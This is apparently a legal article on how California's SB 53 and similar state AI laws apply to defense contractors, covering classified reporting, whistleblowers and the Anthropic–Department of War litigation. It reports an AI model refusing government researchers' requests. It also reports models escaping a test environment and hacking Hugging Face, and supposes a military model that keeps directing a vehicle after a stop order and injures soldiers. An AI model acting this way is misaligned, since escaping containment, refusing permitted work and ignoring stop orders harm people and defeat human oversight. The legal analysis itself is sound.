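The detention company GEO Group has lost a case in the Ninth Circuit that resembles *Penn Dairies*. Detainees did much of the work at its 1,575-person immigration detention center in Tacoma, Washington, usually for $1 a day. Nearly 100 worked in the kitchen each day alongside 13 outside employees. GEO estimated that it would need about 85 more full-time workers without detainee labor. A jury awarded the detainees $17.3 million for violations of the state's minimum-wage law, and the judge awarded the state almost $6 million more.

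In *Nwauzor v. The GEO Group, Inc.* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld both awards 2–1. Judge William Fletcher wrote that the wage law raised the cost of federal work without controlling that work. The law required nothing of federal officials and did not determine which jobs detainees did. The Justice Department argued that Washington State could not have imposed its minimum wage if Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had run the work program itself. Fletcher answered that ICE did not run the program, since GEO wrote the job descriptions, set the schedules and managed the payroll.

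That answer also applies to most AI contracts because, under *Nwauzor*, a private developer that does the training itself cannot claim the Department of War's immunity. GEO's petitions at the Supreme Court challenge this reasoning. GEO Group (2026) calls the Ninth Circuit's immunity ruling "profoundly wrong" and says the federal appeals courts are divided, while Washington State (2026) denies any split.

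*Nwauzor* is an imperfect match for AI developers because GEO's contract helped the detainees' case. It required GEO to obey state labor laws and to follow the stricter standard if federal and local rules differed. ICE had set $1 a day as the minimum pay and had not objected when GEO paid up to $5. A developer could distinguish the case if its contract did not require it to follow state law, or if the government had specified the practice the state was trying to change.

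The judgment also led GEO to suspend the program, with ICE's approval, after the trial judge ordered the company to pay the minimum wage or end it. When the full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case in August 2025, a dissent warned that states could now impair any federal policy by regulating contractors instead of the government. The warning is exaggerated, because the majority would still reject a state law that controlled federal operations. But it identifies a real weakness in the distinction between cost and control, since a high enough cost can end a program.

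A 2017 California law was more closely tied to federal operations than a minimum wage is. It required employers to notify their workers within 72 hours of learning that federal officials would inspect records of the workers' eligibility. The duty arose only because of federal enforcement, and the notices could warn the people officials wanted to find. In *United States v. California* (2019), the Ninth Circuit refused to block the requirement while the case continued, because the notices came from private employers and did not burden the federal government in a way that immunity forbids.

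The trial judge had blocked another part of the same law, which punished employers for voluntarily letting immigration agents into private areas of a workplace without a warrant. Under these rulings, California could make a company share information connected with federal activity but could not punish it for cooperating with federal officials. SB 53's reports are more like the required notices, and they mostly concern the developer's own models. The act does not penalize a company for working with the military.

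State inspections go further than notices. After the Ninth Circuit ruled on California's detention-center inspections in 2019, Washington State passed its rules for conditions at the Tacoma center, including one that lets health officials inspect it. The Ninth Circuit ruled largely for the state in August 2025 and, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket, refused to rehear the case in February 2026. None of SB 53's duties involves state inspectors. Illinois's annual audit is closer to an inspection, but a private auditor conducts it and examines the developer's whole business.

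### Suing an AI company under general law

States can also act against AI companies without using a frontier-AI law. On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's models had broken out of a testing environment, connected to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*. His office says this created a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with public safety) and broke the state's ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices.

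The L.A. Times' account mentions neither a claim under SB 53 nor a federal defense from OpenAI. General law has an advantage for the state, because the attack may not fit SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The attack would fit more easily in the category for models that deceive their developers than in the categories that require death, injury or catastrophic harm. SB 53 could still matter if OpenAI had departed from its published framework. California's unfair-competition law also lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

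The reported allegations do not involve military work, so OpenAI would have difficulty claiming immunity as a federal contractor. Even if the attack had happened while the company was testing a model for the Department of War, the contract-conflict clause would not protect it, because the clause does not apply to California's nuisance and unfair competition laws. The company would then have to show that federal law preempted the claims or that the government had authorized the specific conduct that caused the harm.

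Rubenstein thinks contractors can still face many claims of this kind. A detention company that advertises compliance with federal standards and then fails to meet them can be liable under state consumer law. An AI company that falsely told the public it applied the same safeguards to all its models, including military ones, would face a similar risk. Rubenstein adds that contractors' employees lack the constitutional immunity from state criminal law that federal officers can claim.

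But a nuisance suit is in one respect harder to reconcile with federal supremacy than SB 53 is. SB 53 leaves a company to write its own safety procedures, whereas a judge who finds a nuisance can order the company to change them. If that order governed how a contractor tested a model under a military contract, the contractor could compare it to the California cleanup standards that the Ninth Circuit struck down in *Boeing*. Damages for past harm would be easier to defend.

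### How military AI differs from liquor

Contractors can reply that requiring a report about an AI model affects military decisions more than requiring a label on a liquor bottle. The clubs at Grand Forks and Minot sold liquor for recreation, while the Department of War may use a frontier model to analyze intelligence or plan operations, and its choice of which capabilities to buy is itself a military judgment. Stevens allowed for this distinction when he said that courts should defer to the armed forces on discipline and operations, but not on "civilian commercial issues" such as the price of whiskey.

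This is a good reason not to treat the liquor case as settling every application of SB 53. For example, the department might order a model that is unusually good at attacking computer networks. The developer would have to assess the risk that the model could be stolen and publish a summary of that assessment, subject to redactions. California would then be making the company account publicly for the dangers of something the military had ordered, even though the state had not chosen the model's capabilities.

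California's best response is that most of the act concerns what the developer does with its own technology. Because of the federal-activity exclusion, the developer does not have to justify how the department fights. The technology could be stolen before delivery, and the theft would threaten Californians as well as the military. A state has an ordinary public-safety interest in a dangerous product stored within its borders, even if the eventual buyer is the Air Force.

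The military also has fewer alternative suppliers for frontier AI than it had for milk or liquor. In 1941 the Army could have bought milk from outside Pennsylvania, and the bases in North Dakota could have used a local wholesaler. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the four that won Pentagon awards in July 2025 all have offices in California, so the Department of War cannot easily find a supplier beyond the state's reach. SB 53 does not let California stop a sale, but if it did, this shortage of alternatives would be a serious problem.

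Brennan's concern about other states copying North Dakota has some force here too. After a serious accident, a developer could have to notify all three states on different deadlines, although it should be able to report the same facts to each. If many states required different tests before a model's release, the burden would be much heavier, and a contractor could argue that the combined rules were delaying military deliveries.

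A court applying Brennan's approach would want evidence of that delay. In the liquor dispute, the government could name the companies that had withdrawn, the brands they sold and the price increase per case. A developer seeking immunity from SB 53 would need to show something comparable, such as a model that arrived months late because of a state duty. The Department of War could supply some of this evidence, since it would know which deliveries were late and whether the delay affected an operation.

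## State duties to publish and report when the work is classified

The arguments for and against contractor immunity lead to different results only where a state duty actually interferes with defense work. Secrecy is a likely source of interference, because state law may require a contractor to report information that federal law forbids it to share. Both sides accept that federal law prevails in such a conflict, but they could still disagree about how much of SB 53 would continue to apply, which depends on how far secrecy law extends.

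Suppose a large frontier developer in California sells a model to the public and also has a contract with the Department of War. The developer fine-tunes a copy on secret intelligence reports and installs it on a classified military network. SB 53 covers the copy because the computing used to train the original counts toward the 10^26-operation threshold. Assume also that the developer's framework treats this fine-tuning as a substantial modification, so the delivery requires a new transparency report.

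The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that the Pentagon wants secure environments where AI companies can train military versions of their models on classified data. At the time, models could read such data but not learn from it. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would need security clearances to see it. According to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*, the training would take place in a data center approved for classified projects. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in May that eight companies' models already had approval to run on networks that handle secret and more highly classified data.

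### Who may see classified information

The classification system rests on Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009. Only designated federal officials can decide to classify information, and only if they expect its disclosure to damage national security. To see it, a person needs a favorable eligibility decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" the information for official work. Holding state office does not satisfy any of these conditions.

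A federal regulation, 32 CFR part 117, applies the classification system to contractors. Under eCFR's *Safeguarding classified information*, a contractor may disclose classified information only to authorized people, and may not pass one agency's information to another federal agency or to any court without permission. Much of what SB 53 requires is summaries, but under eCFR's *Classification*, employees who paraphrase or restate classified information must mark the new text as classified too.

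Breaking these rules can also be a crime. The Espionage Act provides up to ten years in prison for someone who lawfully holds national defense information and willfully gives it to a person "not entitled to receive it". Another statute protects codes and communications intelligence, which could matter if the training data came from intercepted messages. Neither has an exception for disclosures that a state law requires. In *United States v. Morison* (1988), the Fourth Circuit looked to the classification rules to decide who is "entitled", and upheld the conviction of a Navy intelligence analyst who had sent satellite photographs to a British military magazine.

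In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held five to three that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints, could not review the Navy's reasons for denying a security clearance. Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a Navy facility in Washington State that serviced Trident submarines. He lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking problems, and he appealed to the board. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the President's authority over classified information comes mainly from his constitutional role as commander in chief and does not depend on a grant from Congress.

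Under *Egan*, a federal board could not overrule the Navy on access to classified information, so a state has even less room to do so. California cannot authorize its own emergency officials to see military secrets, and a state judge cannot decide that the attorney general needs to know them. But *Egan* concerns such access, so it does not give contractors immunity for everything they do on a classified project.

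### The transparency report

In the example, federal law would forbid the company to publish what the training data contained or what the copy can now do with it. A contractor also needs the agency's approval before it publishes even unclassified information about a classified contract, with a few exceptions. Unless the agency objects, the company may announce that it has the contract, describe the subject in general terms if that description is unclassified, and usually give the total price.

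These exceptions cover little of what SB 53 requires. The company's website and contact details pose no problem, but the release date and intended uses would normally need approval. The list of supported languages might too, because a newly added language could reveal whose communications the military wants to read.

The report is due by delivery, but the contractor rules set no deadline for the agency's answer. If the agency has not replied by delivery, the company can publish what it is free to publish and redact the rest.

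SB 53's redaction provision resolves most of these problems. It allows companies to redact published documents on several grounds, and the most useful here is compliance with federal law. The company only has to show that federal law forbids the disclosure, without persuading California that the information is dangerous or asking the state's permission first.

The company must justify each redaction, but the justification could be brief, such as a statement that it removed test results because they were classified. Similarly, the contractor rules tell contractors to put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum where possible. The public could then read the report without the addendum.

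Keeping the full text for five years may be harder. Contractors can normally keep classified material for two years after a contract ends. To keep it longer, they must justify the request, and if the agency refuses, they must destroy the material. Without an extension, a company could keep a report for five years if it wrote it at the start of a long contract, but only for about two years if it wrote it just before the contract ended. The company could seek an extension by arguing that the report is one of its essential records, which is an accepted reason. If the agency still refused, federal law would excuse the company from keeping it.

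Redaction does not work if the existence of the delivered copy is secret, because even a heavily redacted report would reveal that the company had delivered something. The company then could not publish a report at all, and the state duty would give way. In California, the contract-conflict clause would lead to the same result, because the document that tells a contractor what is classified is part of its contract.

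### Summaries of risk from internal use

The company's engineers use the copy while they fine-tune and test it, which probably counts as internal use until the military takes over. If the company assesses the catastrophic risk from that use, it must send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers to submit these summaries through a confidential online portal.

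Federal law forbids the company to send classified information through the portal, however well Cal OES protects it. SB 53 exempts the summaries from public records requests and tells Cal OES to limit access to staff with a "specific need to know". That phrase resembles the federal test, but to receive classified information the staff would also need federal eligibility and a nondisclosure agreement.

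The redaction provision covers only documents that a developer publishes, so it doesn't apply here, and the company would have to rely on federal preemption for whatever it left out. It could still send a summary of risks from internal use of the commercial model and an unclassified statement that it had assessed a version for a federal customer. SB 53 lets a developer replace the quarterly schedule with another reasonable one, which could give the agency time to review that statement.

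### The incident report

Suppose the copy keeps directing an unmanned vehicle during an exercise after its operators order it to stop, and the vehicle injures two soldiers. If the company learns of the accident, it must report it as a loss of control that caused injury. California's form has four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The Department of War might classify the date of the exercise, the vehicle and the way the model failed.

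A report without the classified details could be very short. The company might report only that a version of its model adapted for a federal customer was involved in a loss of control that injured people, if the department agreed that this was unclassified. SB 53 lets a developer amend its report when it learns more, and a company could use the same procedure to add details that the department later declassified.

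The rule requiring approval to release unclassified facts applies to public disclosures, so it does not clearly cover a confidential report to Cal OES. But the contract may set a stricter limit, and separate federal controls apply to some sensitive unclassified information. The department might also worry that the report would be passed on, because Cal OES and the attorney general may send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor and other state agencies, although they must first "strongly consider" any national security risk.

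California's 15-day deadline would often leave enough time to ask the department what the company may say, but New York's 72-hour deadline might not, especially if the accident were still under investigation. Even if a newspaper reported the accident first, the company could not confirm classified details, because a leak does not declassify information.

### The 24-hour warning

The duty to report an imminent danger is the easiest to reconcile with secrecy, because the company need not report to a California agency. An analysis for the California Assembly describes it as a duty to report to law enforcement, which could include the FBI. Contractors must already report possible espionage, sabotage and terrorism at their sites to the FBI. For an accident on the classified network, the safest recipient would be the Department of War, because the company may need permission to share the department's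 secrets even with the FBI.

Reporting to a federal agency would not be enough if people outside the base were in danger. If the unmanned vehicle were heading for a public road, the company could warn local police that a vehicle was out of control without explaining the model behind it. When an imminent threat to life requires it, Executive Order 13526 also allows an agency head or designated official, but not the company, to share classified information with people who are normally ineligible to receive it.

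According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a developer that has alerted law enforcement must still file the ordinary report with New York's new office within 72 hours.

### An equivalent federal rule

California could avoid most of the conflict over incident reports by designating an equivalent federal rule, which need not require any report to California. A developer that declared its intent to follow that rule could send the classified details to cleared federal officials and would not have to report the incident to Cal OES. Developers would still have to publish transparency reports and submit summaries of internal-use risk.

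Cal OES does not appear to have designated any federal rule, and its SB 53 page mentioned none in August 2026. The existing reporting rules for cleared contractors, in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), would be poor candidates.

| | SB 53 incident report | Federal report of compromised secrets | Federal cyber-incident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception by a model | Loss, compromise or suspected compromise of classified information | Cyber incident on an approved classified system |
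| Deadline | 15 days | Promptly after a preliminary inquiry confirms it | Immediately |
| Recipient | Cal OES | Agency that oversees the contractor's security | Department of War's security office |
| Covers the injured soldiers in the example | Yes | Only if the accident exposed secrets | Only if a cyber incident was involved |

The federal rules require faster reporting and apply even when no one is hurt. But SB 53 also requires a designated rule to be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and these rules are intended to protect secrets and networks. A new Department of War rule on accidents involving AI models would fit much better. California would then depend on the department to write and enforce the rule, because state officials would rarely see the reports.

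### Whistleblowers with classified information

Suppose one of the company's cleared safety engineers learns that managers delivered the copy without running the tests the company's framework requires. SB 53 protects her from retaliation if she tells the state attorney general, but federal law forbids her to include classified details. SB 53 restrains only her employer, so it would not protect her from prosecution or from losing her clearance.

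The contractor rules also require companies to discipline employees who violate them and to report what action they took. If the engineer disclosed secrets and then sued over her punishment, this federal duty would help the company meet SB 53's high standard of proof, unless the company had treated similar violations more leniently. If the government revoked her clearance, a state court might order the company to take her back, but under *Egan* it could not restore the clearance, so she could still lose the classified work.

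SB 53 also protects disclosures to "a federal authority", which is the safer route. The Pentagon's inspector general has staff with clearances, and a separate federal statute bars defense contractors from punishing employees who tell an inspector general about a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The engineer could still tell the California attorney general unclassified facts, perhaps including that the company had skipped a test it had publicly promised. But she might struggle to judge which facts were unclassified, and a mistake could end her career.

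SB 53 also requires a large developer to share reports from its internal anonymous channel with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone accused of wrongdoing. Some directors of a cleared company may lack access to classified information, because the rules let companies formally exclude them. The company would have to send classified reports through an approved system and give those directors an unclassified version.

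### The commercial model

Secrecy law has almost no effect on the company's duties for its commercial model. The government can normally classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A model that the company trained earlier with its own money and data doesn't meet that test.

Atomic energy law makes an exception for nuclear weapons: the Energy Department may classify certain information about them even if a private company generated it without a federal contract. A company that tested whether its commercial model could help design a bomb might therefore have to keep some results secret. SB 53 would let it redact those results from a published report.

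The two versions are harder to separate when a classified finding applies to both. For example, testers on the military network might find a way to make the copy ignore its safeguards, and the commercial model might well have the same weakness. The company could not publish the classified finding. But SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company could not keep claiming that the commercial model's safeguards were reliable.

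The company's best option would be to test the commercial model separately on unclassified systems. It could generally publish results that contain no classified information, but it should ask the department first, because describing the new test might reveal the earlier finding. It could also fix the weakness without explaining how it learned of it. If the department insisted on keeping secret a flaw that affected the public, state and federal rules would conflict, and the federal rules would probably prevail.

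### What a state official without a clearance can check

An official at Cal OES or in the attorney general's office could check whether the company had published a redacted report on the copy and described the redactions, and whether its framework covers versions made for federal customers. The public documents would not show whether the promised tests took place, what the results were, or whether an accident went unreported.

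The official also could not easily tell whether a redaction was justified. Executive Order 13526 forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but the federal government enforces that ban. The contractor can challenge a classification decision with the agency and, if it gets no answer after 120 days, appeal to a federal panel, though it must protect the information in the meantime. A company that has little interest in publishing would have no reason to start a challenge.

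Suing the company might not produce the evidence. A contractor may not give classified information to a state court without federal instructions, and it needs permission to show the information to lawyers it has hired for the case. The attorney general could still sue over conduct that can be shown with unclassified evidence, such as a failure to publish any report, but a claim that the company had tested the copy badly would be much harder to prove.

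*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while letting government bodies verify their claims. California would have to trust the claims in the classified copy unless federal officials verified them.

Outside auditors could fill part of the gap. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that two new California laws will set up a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a registry of auditors. A registered auditor would still need a security clearance to see classified work, and a company can get one only if a federal agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it. The developer might therefore have to sponsor its own auditor, which would weaken the auditor's independence. Illinois's mandatory audits would face the same obstacle, since auditors there would also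 need federal permission to see classified material.

The Department of War could allow some direct state oversight. The contractor rules do not limit whom an agency can give access to, and federal officials once showed an inspection report on the secret Groom Lake site to cleared Nevada officials. A 2010 executive order lets governors see classified information without a background check, but they cannot pass that access to their staff. A few cleared officials at Cal OES could read a full report on the injured soldiers, but they could not share the classified details with uncleared colleagues, and the attorney general could not use those details in a lawsuit without federal permission.

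## When a defense contract conflicts with a developer's safety framework

Secrecy limits what a contractor may tell a state about a military model, but a contract can also change how the contractor builds the model. SB 53 penalizes a large frontier developer that breaks its frontier AI framework, and a military customer may want a model with fewer restrictions than that framework promises. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic fought the Department of War over restrictions on military use. The dispute did not involve SB 53, but it shows how much pressure a federal buyer can put on a developer.

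### What Anthropic and the department demanded

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Those customers accepted a usage policy that allowed more than the commercial one, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system attacks people without a human making the decision.

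In fall 2025 the Defense Department planned to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

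The department mainly objected to a supplier setting limits on military decisions. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company from defense work. Alternatively, he might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private industry for national defense.

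Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Hegseth formally designated the company on March 3 under two separate statutes. On March 4, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the department's risk assessment, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

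### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic filed two suits on March 9 because the statutes send challenges to different courts. In California, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked the President's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation made under section 3252 of the military procurement code. The injunction did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from switching to another supplier.

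On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the description in Section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a model after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. Lin also held that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors end all business with Anthropic.

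The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, it refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges thought a contained financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

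The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive was irrelevant. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court considered it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updated versions.

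The two courts also read the evidence differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms. Lin had discussed what appear to be the same incidents. In her account, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Amodei had also assured the department that he had no objection to the operation.

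Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the 2018 act to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. She wrote that a contractor would now have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

| | California case | Washington case |
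|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the department, September 25, 2026 |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation and the wider bans | The department may keep Claude out of its systems and contracts |
| Further review | Government's appeal of the March injunction, on hold in August | Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court |

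Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court still had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive branch since 2018.

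According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the exclusion requires a contractor to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer instructs it to in writing. But the department had set September 30 as its deadline for ending all work with the company, so such instructions may have become more common since.

### Whether SB 53 covered the disputed limits

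Both limits were in Anthropic's usage policy, which sets contract terms for customers. SB 53 requires a company to follow a separate document, its frontier AI framework. Accepting the department's terms would therefore have breached that duty only if the framework also promised to keep the limits.

The surveillance limit has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. Mass surveillance could do enormous damage to privacy and political freedom, but the act's definition covers only deaths, serious injuries and property damage, and its list of incidents does not include surveillance. California therefore could not have penalized Anthropic for failing to manage catastrophic risk if it had abandoned this limit.

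The limit on autonomous warfare partly overlaps with the act. SB 53 lists conduct by a model without meaningful human oversight that would be murder or assault if a person did it. An autonomous weapon that mistakenly killed more than 50 civilians might qualify. But an attack the military lawfully ordered would be federal activity, which the act excludes, and lawful killing in war is not murder. Amodei's concern about reliability is closer to what SB 53 covers than a moral objection to autonomous weapons would be, because it is about mistakes.

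The act's transparency reports might not have revealed a change either. They must list restrictions that apply generally to a model's use, so if Anthropic had dropped a limit only for the Department of War, its report on the public version of Claude could have stayed the same.

A more direct conflict would arise over cyberattacks. A developer might promise in its framework to train every model to refuse to help attack a power grid, since such an attack could cause over $1 billion in damage. The department might want authorized military operators to have a version without that training. Under Katsas's reasoning, the training could count as manipulating the product, so a developer that kept its promise could be excluded as a supply chain risk. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could now use the 2018 act against other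 American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

### The terms federal buyers want

Hegseth made the demand general policy before the dispute with Anthropic became a legal case. In a January 9, 2026 memorandum, he instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in all of the department's contracts for AI services.

The provision stops a developer from forbidding a lawful military use by contract, but by itself it doesn't require the developer to train the model in any particular way. A developer could accept the provision and still deliver a model that refused some lawful requests, although the department might then consider the model defective. Whether the provision conflicts with a safety framework therefore depends on the rest of the contract, especially any term requiring the developer to remove safeguards.

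A National Security Presidential Memorandum of June 5, 2026 (NSPM-11) addresses control of a model after delivery. According to Mondaq, it requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's prior approval. The memorandum also directs agencies to terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policies.

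NSPM-11's approval requirement could conflict with a developer's safety framework more directly than the "any lawful use" provision does. SB 53 makes developers explain how they will respond to critical safety incidents. A developer might promise to suspend a model if it began deceiving its operators, but under NSPM-11 it would need approval before suspending a military copy. If the department installed the copy on a closed network, the developer could not suspend it even with approval. Lin found that Anthropic could neither alter nor shut down a model it had delivered to the military.

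NSPM-11 instructs federal agencies, so it binds a developer only when an agency puts its requirements into a contract or regulation. By itself, the memorandum would be a weak excuse for a developer that breaks its safety framework. It bars national security agencies from using AI for unauthorized or unlawful surveillance, but this does not fully address Anthropic's concern, because the company objected to surveillance that might be legal under outdated laws.

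Congress may add its own terms through the annual defense authorization bill. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, compared the House and Senate versions as they stood in July. One proposal would change the defense procurement rules to prevent contractors from training commercial models on government data without permission for that use. If it became law, it would help keep military and commercial models separate, which would make it easier for a state to apply its rules to the commercial one.

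Both versions would also give the government broad default rights to use software developed under its contracts, though the Senate version would limit this to noncommercial products. Both would expand the military's authority to reverse engineer what it buys. If model weights counted as software under these provisions, the department might be able to remove safeguards itself. The developer's framework would then matter less, because SB 53 does not regulate changes that a federal agency makes to its own copy.

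### Two ways for a developer to avoid a penalty

Suppose a developer has promised in its safety framework not to release a model capable of serious cyberattacks until it has trained the model to refuse them. The Department of War then offers a contract for a copy without that training. The developer could sign and rely on the contract-conflict clause, or change its framework before delivery.

The contract-conflict clause would help a developer most if the contract expressly forbade a safeguard in the developer's framework. The developer could then argue that it could not obey both the contract and SB 53's duty to follow its framework. California might answer that there was no strict conflict, because the developer could have revised its framework and then obeyed both. No court has decided the point. California's argument has some force, but the act doesn't require a company to change its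 framework before it relies on the clause.

Changing the framework is safer than violating it. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer does not need the state's approval, and the act sets no standard that the justification must meet. A developer could write that models on closed government networks will rely on the customer's access controls instead of refusal training. It could not exempt military models, because the framework must cover its frontier models generally. It would also still have to explain how it protects the military copy of a model from theft.

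The developer has to revise its framework before it delivers the model, because delivering first would break the framework then in force. The case is harder if managers adopt a revision on Monday, deliver the model on Tuesday and publish the revision four weeks later. The developer could say it had followed its current framework, but the attorney general could reply that the public promise remained binding until the company publicly replaced it. A cautious company would therefore publish the revision before delivering the model.

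A developer under a compulsory order would have a different defense, because the Defense Production Act protects companies from damages and penalties for actions that result from complying with an order under it. If Hegseth had used the act to make Anthropic supply a model without safeguards, that protection would probably have covered an SB 53 penalty. Lawyers could still dispute whether the act allows the government to demand a version of a product that the company has chosen not to make.

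### How much leverage the state has

SB 53 gives California little power to make a developer keep a safeguard that the military wants removed. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and a developer can avoid it by publishing a revised framework. A federal buyer can threaten much larger losses. Anthropic feared that the full set of federal measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The 2018 act's exclusion alone would probably cost it less, because defense contractors could still use Claude in unrelated work.

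California can make public that a company has weakened a safety promise. Customers and employees could then read the company's stated reason, unless the company redacted it for national security. Bad publicity may matter to a company that markets itself as careful, but the company could also present the change as patriotic cooperation, and some customers would approve.

SB 53 lets developers write their own safety frameworks, so a developer cannot credibly tell the department that state law prevents it from removing a safeguard. The department knows the developer can rewrite its framework, and a determined buyer can press it to do so. If California prescribed the safeguard itself, the developer would have a stronger reason to refuse, and the state would have more influence over the negotiation. But that law would be easier to challenge in court than SB 53, because California would be dictating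 how a contractor builds a military system. A ban on delivery would be even more vulnerable, because it would override a federal choice of supplier, much as the Arkansas license requirement did in *Leslie Miller*.

Varona (2026) reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic argued the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If the full court reversed the ruling, a developer could refuse such demands with less risk, but it could still lose the contract, since even Lin accepted that the department may choose its own AI supplier.

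### Liability for a model built to military specifications

A developer that avoided a penalty under SB 53 could still be sued if its model later hurt someone. The most important federal defense to such a suit comes from a case about a Marine helicopter that crashed off the coast of Virginia in 1983. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, so water pressure held it shut.

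In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court recognized a defense for military manufacturers by a vote of five to four. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that choosing a design for military equipment involves balancing safety against combat effectiveness, and that federal officials should do this without state juries second-guessing them. The defense applies when the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any danger that the manufacturer knew of and the government did not.

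Scalia also explained that the defense would not apply if an official ordered stock helicopters by model number, because the government would have no particular interest in which way the hatch opened. State law could then hold the manufacturer responsible for the hatch's design.

A commercial AI model resembles the stock helicopter. Suppose the department licenses a standard model under an "any lawful use" provision and connects it to a drone, and the drone mistakes a medical team for an enemy unit. The provision allows the department to use the model for targeting but does not specify how the model should recognize a target, so the developer would struggle to meet the first part of the test.

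The defense has a better chance with a model built to order. If the department required the developer to remove refusal training, and the harm occurred because the model didn't refuse, the government would have specified the feature that caused the injury. But if the same model misidentified the medical team, the specification might not help, because it didn't call for that error. Developers often cannot trace a mistake to a particular design choice, and a contract may specify only a test score. An approved training method and detailed test conditions would strengthen the defense.

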